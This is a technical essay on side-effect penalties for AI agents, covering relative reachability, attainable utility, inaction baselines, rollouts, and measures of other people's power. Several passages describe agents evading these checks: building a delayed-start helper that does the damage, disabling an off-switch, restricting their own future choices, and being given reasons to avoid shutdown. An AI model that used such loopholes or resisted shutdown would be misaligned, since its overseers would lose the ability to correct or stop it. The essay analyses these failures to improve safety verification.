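Relative reachability failed two tests here, using the initial inaction baseline and counting only decreases. AUP fails Offset with that baseline, and Correction when it counts only decreases. Turner and colleagues therefore attribute AUP's better results to these two design choices, and they expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it adopts both. The 2018 paper supports them on offsetting, since relative reachability passed Vase with the stepwise baseline, but it has no off-switch results with that baseline. The ablation is therefore good evidence about baselines, but weak evidence that auxiliary rewards are a better way to count options than states.

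Each of these grids isolates one incentive the researchers had already thought of. Krakovna and colleagues describe avoiding these behaviours as a bare minimum, and say there may be other bad incentives they haven't considered.

### Should an agent ever undo its own effects?

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had come to prefer the initial inaction baseline, because some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to close the door as well as the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt. They suggest using the task reward to distinguish the two cases, by rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done. In the example with the child, a reward of 1 for each step with an intact vase makes keeping the vase worthwhile if the penalty weight is below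 about 28. If the agent instead gets a single reward for saving the vase, it breaks the vase at any positive weight.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the states it is rewarded for. Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that continues to receive rewards after finishing also has a reason to avoid being shut down. They propose using a causal graph of the environment instead. The agent would have to leave the effects of the completed task in place but could undo its other effects. This works only for tasks with a definite goal state, and someone has to supply the graph.

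In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) suggests, as a compromise for tasks with occasional rewards, restarting the initial inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. The new baseline then includes the rescued vase, but the open door still counts against the agent until it reaches the shop.

According to the post, the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, whereas the initial inaction baseline depends on how much time has passed. A verifier using the initial inaction baseline has to track both the agent's state and the state that inaction would have produced. The stepwise baseline doesn't require this second history, but it gives a penalty for each step, while a guarantee is usually about the result of a whole run.

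In a world where nothing changes by itself, the undiscounted sum of relative reachability's stepwise penalties is at least as large as the overall loss of reachability, because a state that is harder to reach at the end of a run than at the start must have become harder to reach at some step. For the detour around the vase, the sum is 0.076 and the overall loss is 0.056. A verifier that limits the sum therefore also limits the loss. The limit can be very loose, though, because an agent pacing between A and C adds 0.038 to the sum at every step without losing anything permanently. The argument fails when the world changes by itself, since a loss can then occur in the baseline and in reality at the same step and so go unpenalized.

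Stuart Armstrong raises another problem in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. An agent with a stepwise penalty can have different preferences from its future self, and would then give up reward to restrict its later choices. It might accept one penalty for disabling some of its abilities, then act more freely because its actions no longer change what it can attain.

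### A definition of interference and a proof

The 2020 paper gives interference a formal definition. Take away the task reward, so that the agent receives only the bonus for future tasks, and let W(π) be the expected discounted total of that bonus under policy π. There is an interference incentive if some policy has a higher total than the default policy π′:

W(π) > W(π′) for some π

The idea is that an agent with no task has no good reason to depart from the default.

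A world with two states shows how easily the simple bonus, without a reference agent, fails this test. In x₀ the food is on the plate, and in x₁ someone has eaten it. The default action leads from x₀ to x₁, from which there is no return, and another action keeps the world in x₀. Staying in x₀ preserves both future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues show that there is an interference incentive whenever

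F(0) > (1 − γ) F(1)

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the future task is to reach x₀ or x₁. With γ = 0.9, the agent lets the person eat only if the task of reaching x₁ is at least ten times as likely as the other. In their Sushi experiment, the agent with the simple bonus interfered once per episode, and the agent with a reference agent never did. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the averages were 0.64 and 0.05.

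The proof that the reference agent removes the incentive is short. Let N and N′ be the numbers of steps that the agent and the reference agent need for a future task. Since the bonus depends on the later arrival,

γ^max(N, N′) ≤ γ^N′

The right-hand side does not depend on what the agent does. If the agent follows the default policy in a deterministic world, it is always in the same state as the reference agent, so N equals N′ and the two sides are equal. No policy can do better for any task at any time, and the inequality still holds when summed over tasks and steps.

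In a stochastic world the inequality still holds, but the equality can fail, as in the toppled vases example. Another policy may then come closer to the upper bound than the default does.

### Comparing under the same random outcome

Suppose now that the child breaks the vase with probability 0.1 if the agent does nothing. A verifier could compare the agent's world with the baseline in three ways. It could draw the two outcomes independently, compare average reachabilities, or assume that the child behaves the same way in both worlds unless the agent intervenes. The table gives the expected relative reachability penalty for three policies, all of which end with the agent back at the start:

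| Policy | Independent draws | Averages | Same draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.052 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the child out | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Keep the child out, then break the vase with probability 0.1 | 0.052 | 0 | 0.052 |

If the actual and imagined outcomes are drawn independently, the agent has an incentive to interfere, because doing nothing is penalised whenever the actual vase breaks and the imagined one does not. Comparing averages removes that incentive, but an agent that breaks the vase itself as often as the child would have then escapes the penalty. Doing nothing scores better than both interfering and breaking the vase only when the two outcomes share the same draw, which is why Krakovna and colleagues want to condition on the random seed.

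Lindner and colleagues favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes because of a different problem. In a chaotic world, any movement of the agent may eventually change the weather, so almost every action leads to a future very different from the baseline. A large penalty weight then stops the agent from acting at all, and a small one may fail to prevent real damage. Comparing probabilities would average out disturbances that the agent did not cause. They had found no implementation of the idea, and it would have the drawback shown in the last row of the table.

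To compare outcomes under the same random draw, the verifier needs a structural causal model, which gives the next state as a function f(s, a, u) of the state, the action and a random draw *u* that does not depend on the action. The verifier can then combine the same *u* with the agent's action and with doing nothing. However, *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) explains that many causal models have the same transition probabilities but different counterfactuals.

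Suppose the agent calls out to the child, and the vase still breaks with probability 0.1. The shout may have made no difference, or it may have saved every vase that would have broken and broken others that would have survived. The probability that the shout breaks a vase that would have survived can be anything from 0 to 0.1. The expected penalty is therefore between 0 and 0.058, and observing more cases with and without a shout would not narrow that range.

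Listing the possible causal models is impractical even for small worlds. A general model needs one value of *u* for every way of assigning a next state to each pair of state and action. With five states and three actions, that is 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion values. Lally and colleagues avoid this by deriving formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities. In one of their examples, two outcomes with ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 could each have any counterfactual probability from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model, a popular choice, gives 0.35 and 0.65.

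They narrow the bounds with two assumptions. The first is, roughly, that the outcome changes only if the new circumstances favour another outcome relative to the observed one. The second is, roughly, that observing an outcome never makes it less likely in the counterfactual world, or makes an unobserved alternative more likely. In the example, these assumptions give exactly 0.4 and 0.6. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the formulas to models that give only a range for each transition probability. The bounds remain sound and are exact in all but one case.

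These methods start from an observed path. A verifier working before deployment would have to apply them to every path the agent might take, and the certificate would have to list the two assumptions, since data on transitions can't confirm them. But part of the guarantee doesn't depend on which causal model is right. Within each model, the same action in the same state with the same draw has the same result. If the two agents also share their draws during the future task, N equals N′ whenever the agent follows the default, and the proof for deterministic worlds still holds. The verifier can therefore rule out an interference incentive without knowing the right causal model, though it needs to know the model to score anything other than doing nothing.

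### What counts as doing nothing?

An agent in a grid stays put if it does nothing, but an agent driving along a winding road crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that the driving agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee also spills in the baseline. A verifier could truthfully certify that the agent destroyed nothing that inaction would have preserved. If the measure also counts increases, as AUP does, the agent incurs a large penalty for staying on the road, because doing so preserves far more options than crashing.

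Lindner and colleagues add that the initial inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over the wheel from a human while the car is moving. In their view, such penalties can't be used for continuous control until someone solves the open problem of finding safe baselines. An expert could write a default policy such as "follow the road", but that takes time and has to be repeated for other tasks. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a less capable policy as the default.

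In reply to a related question, Vika says the baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen. This position is consistent, and it suits the aim of not blaming the agent for other people's actions. But it doesn't help with the car, where the default is a disaster that only the agent can prevent. A certificate for that case needs a default that is acceptable in itself, and choosing one requires the kind of value judgement that side-effect measures are meant to avoid.

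Definitions of harm also require someone to choose a point of comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires the user to supply the default action or policy and offers no general method for choosing it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default utility, which avoids the need to define inaction but requires someone to put a value on outcomes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline because this baseline counts each action once and does not penalize inaction.

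*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models the agent's absence directly. It adds to the MDP a separate table of transition probabilities for a world in which nobody deploys the agent. The value of that world to the designer is the threshold below which the agent does harm. The table gives a verifier definite probabilities to compute with, and it can account for people carrying on with their own work or a human driving the car.

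The no-agent table does not transfer easily to measures of the agent's own options. Every state of the vase world includes the agent's position, so none of the five states describes a world without the agent. If the modellers added such a state, an absent agent could reach nothing from it. All the baseline reachabilities would then be 0, and a measure that counts only decreases would show no loss even if the agent broke the vase. Marklund and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring what the world is worth to the designer, which requires a probability distribution over the designer's possible reward functions. For reachability, the modellers could instead use the no-agent table to work out what happens to the vase and everything else, and then place an idle agent in the resulting state, but they would still have to decide where to put it.

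## Which delayed consequences escape the measures?

Reachability and attainable utility describe the best an agent could do, so they barely change when a harm has begun but the agent could still stop it. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the harm may never count, because once it is complete it also appears in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. When the vase hits the ground, it would still have broken if the agent had done nothing at the last step.

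### Harm that the agent could still prevent

Turner and colleagues work through an example in which an agent will shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step that the agent stays on. With their discount factor of γ = 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. They count doing nothing for one step as worth 249, because the optimal policy for the auxiliary reward then disables the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore 1, although strictly it should be 0, since the agent is also on during the step it waits. A comparison with being shut down would give a penalty of 250. Dividing by the scale of 249 reduces the penalty of 1 to 0.004.

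Model-free AUP makes this single-step comparison, which is why it failed the off-switch test. It left the switch alone only when the penalty weight was above 1, which is too high for it to finish its task.

The same effect occurs in the vase world. Suppose the agent, standing at the start, bumps the vase so that it rocks on its stand and falls after *n* steps, unless the agent spends one step steadying it. Right after the bump, every state with an intact vase is one step further away than before. The reachability of A drops from 1 to 0.9, that of C from 0.9 to 0.81, and that of B from 0.81 to 0.729. Over the five original states, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.054. If the agent does nothing more, the world ends up in state a, for which the penalty would have been 0.542. The agent gets only a tenth of that penalty, even if it never steadies the vase, because the penalty is calculated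 as if it will.

The future-task reward has the same gap, because the future task begins in whatever state the current task ends in. If the vase is rocking at that moment, the imagined agent can steady it immediately, and the average again falls by only 0.054. The more recent *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also has the gap, because it still bases its penalty on the difference between the value of acting and the value of doing nothing for one step.

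### Harm after the last simulated step

An inaction rollout corrects for this by simulating what happens if the agent does nothing more. One rollout starts from the state the action led to and another from the baseline state, and the measure compares what is attainable later in each. Turner and colleagues' planning agents compare values at step 9. By then the agent that left the switch alone has shut down, so disabling the switch gets the large penalty it should.

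They report the length of the rollout made no difference as long as it covered the relevant interaction. But the shutdown in their grid comes within two steps, and no episode lasts longer than 20 steps, so the experiments give little evidence about longer delays. If the comparison is made at step 9, the penalty is 0.542 when the rocking vase falls at step 9 and 0.054 when it falls at step 10.

Krakovna and colleagues point out this weakness in the 2018 paper and replace the single comparison with a sum over all later steps. If sₖ is the state after *k* steps of doing nothing from *s*, then

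rollout value(s) = Σ over k ≥ 0 of (1 − γ) γᵏ V(sₖ)

The weights add up to 1. The rollout value is thus the expected optimal value for an agent that stays idle for a random time, where the idle period ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. The definition also gives a recursion, in which I(s) is the state after one step of doing nothing in a deterministic world:

rollout value(s) = (1 − γ) V(s) + γ × rollout value(I(s))

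The recursion printed in the paper multiplies the second term by 1 − γ as well, which does not follow from the definition. With γ = 0.9, each extra step of delay would then multiply an effect's weight by 0.09 instead of 0.9. Late effects would have almost no weight, so a verifier should work from the definition.

The discount factor in the rollout need not be the one used for reachability. The table keeps 0.9 for reachability and varies the other:

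| Vase falls after | Single-step comparison | Comparison at step 9 | Sum, γ = 0.9 | Sum, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.054 | 0.542 | 0.342 | 0.518 |
| 10 steps | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.224 | 0.495 |
| 50 steps | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.057 | 0.349 |
| 500 steps | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.057 |

The sum gives late harm very little weight, even though it has no cutoff. At γ = 0.99, a loss that occurs after 500 steps counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its size, or 0.7%. If each step takes a second, 500 steps is just over eight minutes. Late losses are also discounted in the version of relative reachability that Krakovna and colleagues call undiscounted, because "undiscounted" refers only to the reachabilities and the rollout has its own discount factor.

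Distance has a similar effect to delay. Suppose an agent can break a vase 500 steps away by pressing a button. Before the agent presses it, any goal that requires being at the vase has a discounted reachability of at most 0.007, so losing that goal hardly changes the score. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner makes the same point about AUP and a vase on the other side of the planet.

A discount factor closer to 1 would help, but a learning agent then needs more experience to learn the auxiliary values. In the crate grid, Turner and colleagues got the best results at about 0.996, and performance fell for this reason as the factor approached 1. A verifier with an explicit model avoids this problem because it computes the values instead of learning them. As the rollout's discount factor approaches 1, the penalty for the rocking vase approaches the full 0.542, no matter how late the vase falls.

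The future-task algorithms simulate each future task for a fixed maximum number of steps and return 0 if the agent has not reached the goal by then. A task that takes longer counts as impossible both before and after the agent acts, so the agent can make it truly impossible without losing any of the future-task bonus.

Delayed harm is also a practical problem for language-model agents. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that sets up a graphics workflow and later plans to install a newer driver to train a model. The installation looks harmless but would break the earlier workflow. They trained a guard model that first forecasts what is likely to happen, then judges whether the agent should continue. On a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time with this guard and 21.1% with a version trained without the forecasting step. When the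 guard received a summary of what actually happened next, the rate was 5.3%. Forecasting helps, but the forecast puts no upper limit on the harm it leaves out. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that existing remedies such as checkpoints, risk budgets and repeated replanning add overhead that may conflict with the need for speed.

### The open door

Even a rollout of unlimited length can leave the agent with no reason to prevent a delayed effect it has already set in motion. When the agent opens the front door to go shopping, the rollout correctly predicts that the wind will break the vase, and the agent receives the penalty at that point. But once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the agent therefore has no reason to close the door.

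In fact the incentive can be worse than neutral. Take 0.6, the undiscounted relative reachability penalty from the vase world, as the penalty for a broken vase, and ignore the discount in the rollout. The penalties are then:

| Baseline and changes counted | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, decreases only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stepwise, both directions | 0.6 | 1.2 |
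| Initial inaction | 0.6 at every step after the vase breaks | 0 |

A measure that counts increases penalises the agent a second time for closing the door, because this saves options that would otherwise have been lost. Penalising increases also stops an AUP agent from disabling its off-switch. Both actions would prevent a loss that occurs by default, and the measure contains no information about which of the two defaults people want.

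Vika gives a more alarming example, in which an agent driving to point B accelerates toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Because the car then keeps moving by default, the agent receives the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Running the light then adds no penalty, while stopping probably would. A commenter suggests comparing both outcomes with the current state, since hitting someone changes more than braking does. Turner replies that this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a large change from being on.

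Krakovna and colleagues distinguish closing the door from putting a rescued vase back on the belt by whether the effect the agent undoes is part of the task's objective. Keeping the vase intact was the purpose of the rescue, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. Lindner and colleagues make the same distinction and conclude that the problem needs a new baseline.

The remedy proposed in 2020 keeps the initial inaction baseline and rewards the agent in every state where the task remains done. It works in the door example. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at the shop, closing the door delays its arrival by one step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Leaving the door open gains 0.81 in discounted reward but adds a penalty of 4.86β, where β is the penalty weight, so the agent closes the door if β is above about 0.17.

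A harder test is a task whose own effect departs from the baseline and which also has an avoidable side effect. Let *d* be the penalty per step for the task's effect, D the penalty per step for the side effect, and *m* the number of extra steps needed to avoid it. Assume that the two penalties add up, and write q for 1 − γᵐ, the share of the reward that the delay costs. The agent leaves the completed task in place if β is below 1/d, and it avoids the side effect if β is above q/(D + qd). It does both when

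q/(D + qd) < β < 1/d

The left side is smaller than the right whenever D is positive, so a suitable weight always exists in this simple case. This answers part of Lindner and colleagues' objection that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects. But the range of suitable weights can be very narrow. With γ = 0.9, a one-step delay and *d* = 0.5, it runs from 0.18 to 2 if D is also 0.5, but only from 1.82 to 2 if D is 0.005. Small side effects of large tasks are therefore the hardest to prevent. Designers who lower the weight in fixed steps can easily skip such a narrow range and, as Lindner and colleagues warn, may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely.

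Their objection about shutdown remains. A reward of 1 per step is worth up to 10 to an agent that stays on, compared with 1 for a single reward, so the remedy increases what the agent loses by being switched off. The initial inaction baseline also still needs rollouts, because if the episode ends while the vase is falling, there is no later step at which to penalize the agent. For the version that restarts the baseline at each reward, Vika therefore recommends rollouts both at the restarts and at the end of the episode.

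### Running the actual policy

Much of this dispute is about what an agent would learn to do under a given penalty. A verifier with a finished policy can run it in the world model and compare the result with doing nothing from the start, so the step at which a penalty would have been applied does not matter. In this comparison, a policy that closes the door loses no options, while one that leaves it open loses the vase.

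Vika mentions a similar comparison as a possible penalty, computed once at the start of the episode. In the comments she notes that it requires a complete model of the environment, whereas inaction rollouts require only a prediction of what happens when the agent does nothing. A verifier with an explicit world model already meets this requirement. Lindner and colleagues also argue for rollouts that follow the agent's current policy, because an agent that jumps and then does nothing cannot prepare to land. The penalty would shift during training as the policy changes, but a verifier checks a fixed policy.

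This comparison with doing nothing does not detect an agent that rescues a vase from the belt and then puts it back. The vase would have broken anyway, so the agent has removed no option that doing nothing would have preserved. But the agent has failed at its task, and a separate requirement that the vase be intact at the end would detect that failure.

Running the actual policy assumes nobody interrupts it. If someone switches the agent off after it opens the door and before it closes it, the vase breaks. To cover interruptions, the verifier can test every *k* by running the policy for *k* steps and then switching to inaction. The policy that closes the door fails this test at the one value of *k* that leaves the door open, and so would any policy that goes out by that door on a windy day. A less strict test would include the chance of an interruption in the model. If that chance is 0.001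 at each step and the door stays open for one step, the risk to the vase is 0.001, which the verifier can compare with a limit.

### Bounding what the rollout leaves out

In a finite explicit model, a verifier does not have to stop a rollout early at all. If outcomes depend on chance, the rollout values satisfy

rollout value(s) = (1 − γ) V(s) + γ × Σ over next states z of p(z | s, no-op) × rollout value(z)

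Solving this system of linear equations, which has one unknown per state for each goal, gives the infinite sum exactly. The vase world needs five equations for each of its five goal states. A short horizon saves computation, but the verifier then has to account for what the horizon leaves out.

Suppose the verifier adds up only the first H terms, from k = 0 to H − 1. The remaining weights add up to γᴴ. Since reachabilities lie between 0 and 1, the omitted terms can raise or lower the relative reachability penalty by at most γᴴ. A computed penalty of 0.05 with γᴴ = 0.01 therefore proves that the true penalty is at most 0.06. The table shows how many terms this takes:

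| Discount factor | Possible error after 9 terms | Terms needed for an error of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.387 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.914 | 459 |
| 0.996 | 0.965 | 1,149 |

With nine terms and a discount factor of 0.996, the bound is almost useless, because the penalty can't exceed 1 anyway. For AUP with auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, optimal values can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), so the error for each auxiliary reward can be as large as γᴴ/(1 − γ). With the same nine terms and discount factor, that is about 241, while the highest possible optimal value is 250.

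The verifier can often do better by checking which states the rollouts have reached. If the vase has fallen and nothing else will change while the agent is idle, every later term compares the same two states, and the rest of the sum is exactly γᴴ times their difference. In a deterministic world with |S| states, each rollout must return to an earlier state within |S| steps and then repeat the same cycle forever, so the verifier can stop at that point without losing accuracy.

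All of these bounds apply to a discounted sum, to which a total loss of options can contribute arbitrarily little if it comes late enough. A limit on the loss at each of the first H steps does not cover step H + 1, so an agent can pass the check by bumping the vase so that it falls at that step. To extend the limit to every later step, the verifier needs a set of states that the system enters and never leaves, with an acceptable loss in each of them. The verifier can confirm that the system never leaves by checking, for each state in the set, that no single transition the policy or the environment can cause leads out of it.

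*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses a related idea, a backward safety set, to veto actions in a finite world. An agent may pursue its own objective only by choosing among actions that are acceptable for the party it could harm. According to the paper, AUP and the future-task reward instead use an auxiliary reward to protect the agent's own options.

When outcomes depend on chance, a suitable set may not exist. Suppose the agent takes a vase that would otherwise have been safe and leaves it near the edge of a shelf, where it has a 0.001 probability of falling at each step. The probability that it has broken is 0.095 after 100 steps and 0.63 after 1,000, and it approaches 1 over time. For the goal of having an intact vase, the discounted rollout with γ = 0.99 and undiscounted reachability gives a loss of only 0.09. A verifier that accepts losses up to 0.1 would approve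 this agent, even though its action is certain to break the vase eventually.

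## Does preserving the agent's options preserve other people's?

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward all take a maximum over what the agent could do, so a certificate that bounds one of them covers the agent's abilities. The calculation so far leaves out what the vase's owner cares about, which is whether she can still put flowers in it.

### The broken vase and the locked door

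Once the vase is broken, nobody can mend it, so the three states with an intact vase become unreachable for both the owner and the agent. Irreversible damage to shared things generally removes the same options from people and the agent, provided that people can't repair what the agent can't.

Suppose the owner is standing at the start, and the agent locks her in and keeps the only key. The agent can unlock the door at any time, so it can still reach every state it could reach before, and undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 0. The owner can reach only the state she is in. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, her power falls from 1.98 bits to 0, whereas breaking the vase would have left her with 0.86 bits.

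The agent can also lose more options than other people do. A robot that wears out its own gripper, for example, loses many options, while its owner may lose few.

One defence of measuring the agent's options is that people act through the agent. If the owner can tell it to open the door, and it will, then its options are also hers. The future-task reward and the theorem about goals revealed later both assume that the agent itself will carry out the next task. Learning the likely future tasks from human feedback, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, would take account of what people want, but it still wouldn't measure what they can do for themselves. The agent's options therefore count as people's options only as long as it follows instructions, and none of the measures guarantees that it will.

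### Counting gains to protect the off-switch

This is why Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses. The agent's designers have to remain able to correct it, and a decrease-only measure gives no penalty when the agent disables its off-switch. Suppose someone is about to switch off the agent at the start of the vase world, and that it can reach none of the five states once it is off. Disabling the switch then raises its average reachability from 0 to 0.884. A measure that counts both gains and losses gives a penalty of 0.884, which is more than the 0.580 for breaking the vase.

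This choice also penalizes help. If the agent stops a child who is about to run into the vase, the penalty is 0.580, the same as if the agent had broken the vase. An agent that frees a stuck door or clears a blocked hallway also incurs a penalty. A verifier with a fixed penalty limit and no other information would have to reject an agent that saves the vase if it rejects one that breaks it.

Penalising absolute change also protects the off-switch only indirectly. When the agent disables the switch, people lose the option to stop the agent, but the penalty comes from the agent's gain. If the measure counted people's options, including this one, disabling the switch would count as a loss, and there would be no need to penalise gains.

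### A helper that acts in the agent's place

Stuart Armstrong argues that limiting an agent's measured abilities does not necessarily limit what it can bring about. In *Appendix*, the post in which he first set out the problem, a robot must press a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the way would let it teleport. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting, so the robot is penalized whenever its distance from the nearest alcove changes. With a high penalty weight, it zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from the nearest alcove, as its designers intended. But if parts are within reach, it can build a second robot and then do nothing forever. The second robot walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. The first robot's distance from the alcoves never changes, and doing nothing has no penalty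 under the stepwise baseline.

Armstrong's longer post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), explains how to program the helper so that switching it on has no penalty either. The helper does nothing for its first two turns and then acts freely. This also works in the vase world, because the agent can get from the start to any of the five states within two steps, so a helper that stays idle for that long changes none of the agent's reachabilities. The agent switches the helper on and stands still, both without penalty, and the helper walks through the vase on its third turn.

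A long enough inaction rollout detects this, because it simulates what the helper does while the agent is idle. Running the finished policy and comparing the result with inaction from the start also detects it. Armstrong similarly concludes that, under the initial inaction baseline, a helper can't get around a limit on *lost* ability. In one of his examples, a robot gives the helper its only pair of legs. The robot can then no longer reach the button that the auxiliary reward is based on, so it is penalized unless the helper would go there on the robot's orders.

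Limits on *gained* ability do much worse. Another of Armstrong's robots has to stay at least eight squares away from a red button, because any closer it could press the button sooner than if it had done nothing. Its helper can walk right past the button without penalty, because the measure depends on how soon the robot could get the button pressed, and the robot is still at its starting point with no way to redirect the helper. Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine AUP, which tries to limit an agent's power, much more than relative reachability, which tries to make sure the agent keeps enough power. An agent doesn't need a helper if it can restrict its own future actions, for instance by making itself unable to turn while it walks past the button.

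Turner, in a comment on the first post, called this the main open challenge in impact measurement, but thought an agent's own power could probably be defined cleanly. He then proposed using the task reward as the only auxiliary reward and penalising only gains. A helper that held down the agent's ability to earn that reward would then defeat the agent's purpose. Armstrong answered that doing nothing still has no penalty, and that the agent can program the helper so that finishing it on time is no better than finishing it one turn late. No single step then looks like a gain. The proposal also no longer protects the vase, because if the task is to be at the goal, b is worth as much as B and the measure can't distinguish the broken vase from the intact one.

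A commenter on the longer post thought the loophole exists because the penalty does not distinguish people from helpers, and that a robust measure would have to encode specific facts about the environment. Turner disagreed, writing that responsibility was a red herring and that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments. Whether or not responsibility matters, the commenter seems right about the penalty, because a rule that does not distinguish the owner from a machine the agent has built can't protect the owner in particular.

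A verifier has the agent's policy, so it does not have to guess whether the agent will think of building a helper. If the world model includes the parts and what a helper could do with them, a limit on lost options also covers damage by the helper. But the limit counts only options the agent loses, and the agent loses none if a helper keeps everyone else out of the room.

### Measuring what others can do

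Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for the prospects it leaves to others. Apart from a discount, the bonus when the agent finishes in state *s* is

bonus(s) = α × Σ over V of P(V) × V(s)

Each V is a possible value function of someone who may act next, and P(V) is the probability of that function. V(*s*) is the total reward this person can expect from *s*. The "caring coefficient" α sets how much these values count. V can belong to someone who has quite different abilities from the agent's and doesn't act optimally. A decrease-only variant replaces V(*s*) with the smaller of V(*s*) and the value of the starting state, so the agent gets no credit for making anyone better off.

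In one experiment, two agents each need the only key to a factory, and the first receives α times the second's reward in addition to its own. When α = 0, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's own score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it whenever α is above 1/90. When α is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first.

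Adding up rewards allows the agent to help one person while making another worse off. In a second example, an agent that cares a great deal about a garden's owner fences the garden, which forces another person to take a longer route. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also point out that different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, avoid the problem of scales by counting goals. They list pairs of an agent and a goal it can initially reach, then add up the weights of the pairs whose goal the plan makes unreachable. In their example, a robot truck leaves oil on every cell it drives over. The truck can cross oily cells, but a beaver and a raccoon can't. If the truck drives straight to its factory, it cuts the animals off from all three of their listed goals, for a score of 3. If it cleans up some of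 the oil, the score is 1. A second score, which counts disrupted plans, is then 2, because the raccoon can still reach its fountain but not by the path it had planned. A verifier could use the definition almost as it stands, since whether each goal stays reachable is a yes-or-no question.

People also need to know what they can do. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the idea of side effects to changes in what others know or believe. If the agent moves the owner's key to another drawer, she can still open the door in principle, but she may never find the key.

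Empowerment does not require a list of goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of empowerment defined as the mutual information between a person's actions and the state a few steps later, or how many bits of information the actions give about that state. Someone who is equally likely to choose either of two doors has one bit of empowerment if the doors lead to different rooms and none if they lead to the same room. Yang and colleagues argue that reachability can miss a loss of empowerment, because a state may remain reachable when the person's actions no longer affect whether it occurs.

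Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help one simulated user in small grids and measured the effect on a bystander. The bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. This measure counts any drop, however small, so even an assistant with no systematic effect could have a rate of around one half, and five of the eight rates are between 43% and 61%. The 96% rate is much harder to explain this way. That assistant inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps, and in the one layout examined closely, it did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. An assistant with the same abilities that instead maximised the user's empowerment had the lowest rate, 27%. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective increased the bystander's empowerment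 in about half of the affected layouts, but significantly reduced the user's reward.

Turner and colleagues had earlier objected that empowerment is too sensitive to how the actions are encoded. This matters for verification because two modellers could describe the same room differently and reach different verdicts on the same agent.

### What a verifier would have to know about people

Computing Heitzig and Potham's measure requires a world model, a set of possible goals, and a model of what each person would do given each goal, but not knowledge of which goals people actually have. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes an algorithm that computes the measure exactly by working backwards from the final states. If the policy is fixed, a verifier only has to compute the discounted probability that a known random process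 reaches each goal, without taking a maximum.

Whether a person's measured power rises or falls can depend on the model of their behaviour, though. Suppose the agent cuts a menu from 100 options to 19, and each of the person's possible goals is to get one particular option. Ignoring discounting, the power of someone who never makes mistakes falls from 6.6 bits to 4.2. Now suppose the person makes mistakes, but is e³ (about 20) times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option. She gets what she wants 17% of the time from the long menu and 53% of the time from the short one. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred exponent of 2, her power rises from 1.5 bits to 2.4. A verifier that has to allow for both kinds of person therefore can't certify that the agent has preserved the person's power.

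A measure that assumes people act optimally, like the goal count for the truck, needs no model of their behaviour. It guarantees only that some way of reaching the goal exists, and it may be one that nobody would find.

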